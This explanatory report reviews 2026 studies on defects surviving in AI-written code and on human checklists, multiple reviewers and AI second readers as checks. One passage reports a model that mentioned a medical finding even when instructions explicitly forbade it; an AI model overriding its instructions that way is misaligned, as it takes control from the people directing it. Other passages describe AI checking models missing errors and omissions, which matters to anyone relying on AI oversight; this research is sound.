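*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is the largest record for code. The revised version covers 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) written with AI, from 6,299 public GitHub projects, and reports that 22.7% of the faults in them survived. People often quote the first version, which covered 304,362 commits and put survival at 24.2%. The first version also stated that more than 15% of each AI tool's commits introduced a fault, but the revised range is 7.5% to 14.8%, depending on the tool.

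The researchers identified AI-written commits from labels the tools leave in them. They ran static analysis, which checks code for known problems without running it, on each file before and after the commit. They attributed a problem to the commit if it appeared only afterwards and on a line the commit had changed. They then looked for these problems in the latest version of each project and found 105,364 of the 464,900 they could track.

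About 89% of these faults were code smells, which make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6% could make the program fail, and 4.7% were security problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the reported faults were real.

One of the serious defects was in Firecrawl, a popular open-source project. Devin, an AI coding agent, added a line that passed along a value called `cache`, but nothing in the function defined `cache`, so the program would crash when it reached that line. Anyone who searched the function for the name would have seen the problem, and static analysis finds it automatically. A reviewer was presumably checking what the new function was supposed to do. The maintainer fixed the defect 42 days later.

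The share of faults that reviewers missed could be much higher than 22.7%, because a fault that someone fixed after 42 days had still got into the project. It could also be lower, because Liu and colleagues scanned every branch of each project, including drafts that nobody may have merged. In one of their examples, Claude Code wrote a line in a project called ArchiveBox that silently ignored every error. The fix came within hours, and its description credits comments from an account named cubic-dev-ai, apparently an automated reviewer. That fault counts towards the total even though review caught it.

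The number of faults also overstates the number of separate misses. The 28,931 faults that could make a program fail came from only 1,650 commits, or about 18 each, and a reviewer who skipped one of those commits would have missed every fault in it. Some surviving faults may also have been noticed, since a maintainer may know about an unused variable and not care. Liu and colleagues had no comparable set of commits written without AI, so they can't say whether human programmers leave fewer faults behind.

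### Twice the output, with no more reverts

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a better view of the reviewing itself. It examines 196,212 proposed changes at a mid-sized software company, submitted by 802 of its developers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told developers to double their output with AI within a year. The average developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

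The number of reviewers did not keep up, and each had about twice as many changes to handle. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

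Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) fell slightly, and the share they merged into the product dropped only from 91% to 85%. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reviewers may still have missed some defects.

Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem with it. A silent defect, like those that most participants in the coding agent experiment failed to fix, can remain in a product indefinitely. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month. Reviewers miss defects in 40 of them, and developers revert the 10 that cause visible failures. A year later, the company merges 2,000 changes a month. Reviewers miss defects in 160, and developers revert the 20 that cause visible failures. The revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with a missed defect has doubled from 4% to 8%.

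Developers can also repair a defect without reverting the change. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, AI had raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same repository, but they looked only 7 and 14 days ahead. They add that the company's label for AI-written changes may disproportionately cover safer ones, and that the merge rate is less informative if review has become more lenient.

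### Did anyone read it?

By April 2026, about a third of the changes at that company had no human review. If one of them leaked a password, no reviewer had overlooked it, but records of defects rarely distinguish defects that a reviewer missed from defects in changes that nobody reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most changes people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review, though someone may have read them without leaving a record.

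The lack of review may have more to do with who submits the code than with AI itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations working on AI. About 80% of changes with no sign of AI use got a human review, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people whose work is seldom reviewed may account for it. He et al. similarly found that, for the same author in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review.

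A record that somebody approved a change doesn't show how they read it. An approval without comment could come from a reviewer who studied every line and found nothing wrong, or from one who never opened the file. At He's company, the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. That suggests a shortage of time, but a tired reviewer with plenty of time could produce the same pattern. Other evidence suggests that reviewers put more effort into AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

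The biggest gap in these records is the number of defects that reviewers caught. When a lawyer looks up a citation, finds nothing and deletes it, no court decision records it, and journals don't usually publish the references that a reviewer questioned. If 1,000 invented citations reach a court, Charlotin's list would look the same whether lawyers checking their drafts had removed 500 others (a third of all the inventions) or 50,000 (98%).

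## Tests of ways to catch more unexpected defects

The easiest way to make reviewers catch a defect is to tell them to look for it. In the registration-form experiment, telling reviewers to focus on security raised detection of the leaking error message from 3% to 46%. A similar instruction also helped people writing code. Braz and colleagues describe research by Naiakshina and co-authors in which 40 computer science students wrote code that had to store passwords. None of the students whose instructions left out security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of those asked for a secure solution took at least some precautions.

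However, such an instruction covers only the property it names. If a company adds "check for security flaws" to the assignment about sort order, its reviewers may catch the leaked password but still approve an export that drops customers with no last name. The company could name more properties, review each property separately, give reviewers different jobs, or use an AI model as a second reader. All of these take reviewers' time, and most can produce false alarms.

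### Checklists and guided reviews

A checklist is the obvious way to ask reviewers to check many properties at once. Software engineers have tested checklists since the days of formal inspection, in which several people read a document or program separately, then meet to discuss what they found. Many of these tests compared checklists with ad hoc reading. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) describes ad hoc reading as a search guided largely by the inspector's own interests and experience.

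Several of these comparisons found little difference. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), people with and without a checklist did not differ significantly in defects found, effort spent or false alarms raised. Two earlier experiments with requirements documents, which describe what a program should do, also found no advantage for checklists. Braz and colleagues cite one exception, a study of undergraduates in which checklist readers found more defects and raised half as many false alarms.

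As with computer marks on medical images, though, the total can stay the same even when people find different defects. If a checklist helped reviewers catch the defects it names but made them miss as many others, an experiment that measured only the total would show no effect.

Some checklists also guide people through the review step by step. Pavlína Wurzel Gonçalves, an industrial psychologist, tested this with 70 developers in a University of Zurich study that the magazine Horizons describes. Each developer did one simple review and two more complex ones. Some had no aid, some had an ordinary checklist, and some had a guided one. The guided checklist seemed to help in the simple review, and the ordinary checklist seemed to help in one of the complex reviews.

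Wurzel Gonçalves thinks the guided version interferes with people's own approach when the code is complex. But most of her participants had little experience of code review, and all three groups found few defects, so the experiment is weak evidence about skilled reviewers. Since neither aid helped consistently, chance may also explain part of the pattern.

Reviewers may catch more defects if they have less to hold in mind. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* describes an experiment in which people with more working memory were better at finding defects spread over separate parts of a program, and large, complex changes made reviews worse. The leaking error message is such a defect, because the password enters the program in one place and reaches the log in another. Splitting a large change into smaller ones might therefore help more than adding items to a list.

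No checklist can name every property that a piece of work might violate. Braz and colleagues started from a security checklist of 78 items and cut it to 22 because earlier researchers recommended keeping a checklist to one page. All 78 items concern security, but the customer export function could also garble accented names, run out of memory on a large file, or include customers who had asked the company to delete their records. Each new item leaves less time for the others, and the list still contains only what its writers thought of. Ending the list with an open question such as "Is anything else wrong?" helps only with faults that the reviewer can think of.

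### Different jobs for different reviewers

A team can check each property in a separate pass instead of giving one person a long list. The second look in the vacation-software experiment was similar. Reviewers found almost half of the missed SQL injections, but no more ordinary bugs. The experiment had no group that simply read the code twice, so it can't show that the focus made the difference.

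Perspective-based reading divides the work between reviewers. Each takes the role of somebody who will use the document or program and follows a scenario for that role. In an example from *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020), a reviewer reads requirements as a tester would, by working out how to derive test cases from them. For the customer export function, one reviewer could read as the person who will import the file, and another as an employee with access to the logs. The second reviewer would start from the logging line and reach the password almost at once.

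The evidence for this method is better than the evidence for checklists. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several experiments on requirements documents that favoured it. Basili and co-authors (1996) found it significantly more effective than other techniques among professional developers, and two replications supported their result. Miller and co-authors found it more effective than checklists among 50 students.

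The results are less uniform than that list suggests. It includes work by Sabaliauskaite and co-authors among the experiments with comparable findings, but *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* describes an experiment by the same researcher in which people inspecting design diagrams found 70% of the defects with a checklist and 69% with perspective-based reading, although the checklist took them longer.

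A scenario also gives reviewers a procedure to follow, so some of the benefit may come from the more detailed instructions rather than the role. Most of these experiments used requirements documents and counted the defects that researchers expected people to find, so they don't show how often someone reading as a tester notices a defect that none of the roles cover.

Teams can lose findings when they combine them. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, cites research in which inspection meetings discarded findings, and in which pooling independent readers' reports could produce more false alarms. Meetings often weed out false alarms rather than find new defects, so a team should probably write down everyone's findings before discussing them.

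### What extra reviewers add

The detection rates from the registration-form experiment give a rough idea of how much extra reviewers help. If each reviewer finds a defect with probability p, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers miss the leaking error message independently, the chance that at least one of five reviewers without a security instruction catches it is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. With two reviewers who have the instruction, the chance is 1 − 0.54², or about 71%.

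| Reviewers | Leaking error message | Weak hash |
|---|---|---|
| One, no security instruction | 3% | 21% |
| Five, no security instruction | 14% | 69% |
| One, told to focus on security | 46% | 61% |
| Two, told to focus on security | 71% | 85% |

Adding reviewers is a poor substitute for the instruction when very few reviewers notice a defect without it. Matching one instructed reviewer would take about 20 uninstructed reviewers for the leak, but only four for the weak hash. The figures for the leak are very uncertain, however. If each uninstructed reviewer had a 16% chance of noticing the leak, which is consistent with the data, at least one in a group of five would find it 58% of the time.

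By the same formula, if one reviewer focuses on security and the other on something else, the chance of catching the leak is 1 − (0.54 × 0.97), or about 48%, compared with 71% when both focus on security. In return, the second reviewer is looking for another kind of defect.

Real reviewers are rarely independent. Colleagues have often had the same training, read the same code and dealt with the same past failures, so they tend to overlook the same things. Suppose that in half of all teams 86% of the members would notice the leak, and in the other half only 6% would. The average is still 46%. But a company that picks two reviewers from the same team will catch the leak with probability:

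½ × (1 − 0.14²) + ½ × (1 − 0.94²) ≈ 55%

That is much closer to the 46% for a single reviewer than to the 71% for two independent ones.

Farrag measured such an overlap among AI reviewers. He had an AI model remove three agreed decisions from each of 47 software design documents, 141 in all. Another model then reviewed every document three times, each time in a fresh session. A single review found 62% of the missing decisions on average. If the reviews had been independent, the three together would have found about 95%, but they found only 70%. The model found 79 of the missing decisions in all three reviews, 19 in one or two, and 43 in none.

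Giving the reviewer different information helped far more than repeating the review. When the same model also received the conversation in which a developer and an AI system had drafted the design, a single review found 95% of the missing decisions. Farrag also looked at 140 decisions that two ordinary reviews had missed. A third ordinary review found 11 of them, while a review with the conversation found 121. People with different backgrounds should overlap less in what they miss than copies of one model do, but the result is still a good reason to choose a second reviewer who knows something the first doesn't.

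Extra reviewers also add false alarms, by the same arithmetic. If each one wrongly objects to 10% of sound changes, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of five reviewers will object to 41% of them. The detection rates in the table don't count the harmless lines people question when looking for security flaws, so they make extra reviewers look more useful than they are.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a way to weigh reviewers' time against missed defects. His break-even defect cost is the number of minutes that a way of working saves, divided by the number of extra defects that it lets through. The same calculation works in reverse for an extra review. Suppose that one change in 100 leaks a password, and that a second reviewer spends 15 minutes looking for security flaws, which raises the chance of catching a leak by 45 percentage points:

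15 minutes ÷ (0.01 × 0.45) ≈ 3,300 minutes, or about 56 hours

The company spends 56 hours of reviewing for each leak it catches. This is worthwhile if cleaning up after a leak costs more than the reviewers' pay for those hours, which it easily could if the passwords belong to real customers. The reviewer would also catch other security flaws, which makes the review more valuable. But a company could not afford a separate 15-minute review for every property that might go wrong.

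### A second reading by an AI model

A company could have an AI model do the open-ended review that busy people skip, since having a model reread a piece of work costs little. But the request has to be open-ended, because the models in Shin's radiology scenarios often left out a life-threatening finding when asked to work up a lung nodule.

Shin then tested a remedy on 24 of these scenarios. GPT-4o mini wrote up the nodule and never mentioned the dangerous finding. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the write-up and the original description of the scan, and had to flag any clinically critical finding missing from the write-up. It restored the missing finding in all 24 scenarios. When the scan contained nothing dangerous besides the nodule, the second model raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases (12%). It raised one over the recommended follow-up for the nodule and two over missing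 remarks, and did not invent an acute condition in any of them.

These are promising results from an easy test. The 24 scenarios combined four descriptions of a nodule with six dangerous findings, so they are much less varied than 24 separate patients. Each description stated the dangerous finding in words, so the second model only had to compare two short texts. The true false-alert rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. A hospital might get the same benefit and save a step by adding "and report anything else dangerous" to the first request, but the experiment didn't compare the two approaches.

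More open requests can produce more false alarms about images. Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto pictures of chests and had models count the pairs of ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting, but nearly always did when asked to describe everything it saw. But on 11 pictures with nothing added, GPT-4o reported an artificial object 36% of the time when asked to describe everything, and never when counting ribs. Anthropic's models had fewer false alarms, at most 18%.

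Shin argues that instructions narrow the focus of both people and models. This is his reply to the objection that the models were simply following instructions, since leaving out everything else is a reasonable way to obey a request for a nodule work-up. He says people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction, which is to count passes. The open request then serves as the full-attention control, because it shows that the model can report the finding.

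The reply is convincing about the danger but not about the similarity to human inattention. A patient with a collapsed lung is no better off if the model left it out because it was following instructions. But most people who fail to report the gorilla apparently have little or no awareness of it, whereas a model could process the collapsed lung fully and leave it out as irrelevant to the request. In the three-stage formula, that would be a failure to report rather than a failure to recognise. In one response that supports this possibility, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 introduced the dangerous finding as something it "can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request", so at least in that case the model had registered both the finding and the limits of the request.

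Opus 4.8 was also the exception among the stronger models that Shin tested. It mentioned the dangerous finding in 83% to 96% of the scenarios with a narrow request, and in 96% even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned it in its usable answers, though only nine of its usable answers to the ordinary nodule request could be paired with an answer to the open request.

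Shin ran these tests in June 2026, when GPT-4o was already an old model, and all three companies have released newer models since. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o, so newer models are not necessarily better, and a company would have to test the model it uses. It can do this by giving the model the same material twice, once with the narrow request and once with an open one, and comparing the answers.

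What a checking model is told about the drafting model can also affect how much it checks. Lijo had an AI model check short AI-written briefs against the company filings they were based on. When the instructions understated the drafting model's error rate by a factor of ten, the checking model verified seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. The test used one model and set explicit costs for checking, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Still, describing the drafting model as highly reliable could make the checking model miss errors it would otherwise catch.

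A wrong answer from the second reader can also mislead the person who makes the final decision. Shin cites an experiment in which physicians who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays did roughly 40% worse than those who received accurate advice, whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI system or a colleague.

### Listing the facts to find omissions

Fox and colleagues gave a harder test to what they call AI judges, language models that read the transcript of a medical consultation and the note written from it, then flag problems in the note. To find out what these judges miss, the researchers prepared 500 pairs of notes that differed in one fact. In 298 pairs, one note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202, one note contained a false addition or alteration.

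Unlike Biro's physicians, the eight basic judges were much better at detecting false additions and alterations than omissions. When Fox and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts on the two notes in a pair, the judges ranked a note with a false addition or alteration below the correct version between 79% and 94% of the time. For omissions, they did so between 50% and 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In practice, a judge has only one note to assess, which is harder still. The judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a note was accurate and complete flagged about 40% of the notes with omissions, but also about 32% of the correct ones.

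Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder for a judge to catch than false statements because they leave no text to check. "Is anything missing?" is therefore much harder to answer than "Does the note mention the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" They had a model first list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one. One version used a chain of separate steps and flagged a note only if it lacked a fact that the model had graded as critical. The other put the whole procedure into one long prompt and let the model reason at length.

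Suppose that a clinic produces 1,000 notes, of which 100 have an omission. At the rates that Fox and colleagues measured, the methods would flag:

| Method | Notes with an omission (of 100) | Correct notes (of 900) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask eight times whether the note is accurate and complete | 42 | 289 | 13% |
| List facts and check each, in separate steps | 25 | 24 | 51% |
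| List facts and check each, in one prompt | 37 | 56 | 40% |

Listing the facts makes the flags worth reading, but both versions still miss most of the omissions. They catch a larger share of the critical ones, 40% with separate steps and 59% with one prompt. The separate steps save the clinician time because each flag shows the missing fact, whereas the single prompt returns only a score and the clinician has to reread the note. The single prompt is cheaper, at about five cents a note, roughly a tenth of what the separate steps cost.

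The way a method combines its checks also affects how many defects it catches. Fox and colleagues compared two ways of using the same checks to decide which notes to flag. Flagging notes with a low average caught 8% of the omissions, while flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 21%, with the same rate of false alarms. A typical consultation produced about 38 facts, so one missing fact barely changes the average. A company that reduces a long checklist to one score could miss a serious defect in the same way.

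Two things could make these results look better than they are. First, Fox and some of the other researchers have a commercial interest in such tools. Fox's address is at Composo, a company, and one of the judges tested was a version that the team already runs in production. But that judge performed close to chance on omissions, and the team published its notes and prompts, so there is little sign that they favoured their own product. Second, the physician who agreed with their method on all ten disputed notes was one of the researchers, although the notes didn't show which method had produced which result.

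The method also resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both used a model to list facts from the transcript. The researchers answer that a much cruder method with different prompts scored similarly when they used it to compare paired notes. The results on real notes from commercial products are more worrying for a clinic. Among the notes in which a panel had verified no fault, 44% fell below the single prompt's cut-off, so the researchers had to set a new one. Some of those notes may have contained omissions that the panel missed, but a clinic still can't assume that the published false-alarm rate will apply to its own notes.

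Shin's second model also had to find omissions, and it found all of them with an open-ended request. But each of its scenarios contained a nodule and one alarming finding, while a consultation contains dozens of facts of varying importance. An open-ended second reading probably works well when the omission is alarming and the source is short. For a long document, a company should have the model list what the document ought to contain. In code review, the model could list each requirement in the brief and check for the lines that fulfil it, which might reveal a missing permission check. It would not reveal the leaked password, because the brief has no requirement about the log.

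### Teams of AI reviewers, and what people still catch

AI models can also take on different roles, as people do in perspective-based reading. Farrag tested a Google tool in which a series of AI reviewers with different roles read a software design in five stages and then merge their findings into one report. He compared it with a single review by the same model. Of the planted defects that could be recognised from the document alone, the five-stage review found 67% and the single review found 75%. The five-stage review took about nine minutes, and the single review took less than two.

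Part of the loss came from merging the stages' findings into the final report. The five stages together caught 52% of the planted defects, but the final report included only 45%. Three single reviews together found 54% in less time than the five stages took. However, they left the developer with about 69 findings to read, including duplicates. Most of a typical review's findings matched none of the planted defects, though some may have been other real problems. Other AI models decided which findings counted as detections, and Farrag checked their decisions only briefly.

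Listing types of defects in the single reviewer's instructions made little difference. It found 62% of the missing decisions with the list and 63% without it. For defects visible in the document, such as contradictions and wrong facts, it found 88% with the list and 84% without it. This doesn't show that instructions matter less to models than to people, because the list was general, whereas "focus on security" points people to something they often neglect.

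*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) compared AI reviewers with the objections people had raised in real reviews, rather than using planted defects, which are known in advance. It studied instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project, such as which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. A faulty line in such a file can affect everything the agent does afterwards, and no test suite will catch it.

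Instruction files are easy to overlook. Yang and colleagues examined 2,870 changes that included an instruction file, and 69% of them also changed other files. In a third of all 2,870, reviewers commented on something but not on the instruction file. Some may have read it and found nothing wrong. Still, a company could reasonably require a separate review for these files, so that reviewers don't have to divide their attention between them and the code.

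Yang and colleagues then collected 1,912 objections that people had raised to 446 of the changes, leaving out those that turned out to be wrong. They ran three AI code reviewers on the same changes, with access to the whole project. Each reviewer raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the human objections, and together they raised 6.9%. They did especially badly on whether a rule should exist at all. People had called a rule trivial or of little value 146 times, and the AI reviewers made the same objection once. They caught none of the 38 references to files, commands or practices that had never existed in the project.

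Those very low figures measure agreement with particular people rather than the ability to find defects. An AI reviewer got credit only if it raised the same concern, in the same direction, as a person had. It got none for a valid objection that no person had made. Many of the human objections also depended on what the project's members wanted, which a newcomer could hardly know. Yang and colleagues did not test what share of the human objections a second human reviewer would have raised. The AI reviewers would look much better if that share were 10% than if it were 60%.

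Yang and colleagues did not measure false alarms systematically either. They give an example in which they say two AI reviewers "fabricated" the claim that Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support, when a person had confirmed that it was Java 21. But Java 25 came out in September 2025 with long-term support, so the AI reviewers evidently made the mistake of judging an old change by newer facts, rather than inventing the claim.

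The human objections were not just matters of taste, though. Among those with a recorded outcome, the change's author acted on 71% of the objections that all three AI reviewers missed and 55% of those that at least one raised. Both figures are probably too high, because Yang and colleagues partly relied on authors' reactions to decide which objections were valid, but that doesn't explain the difference between them.
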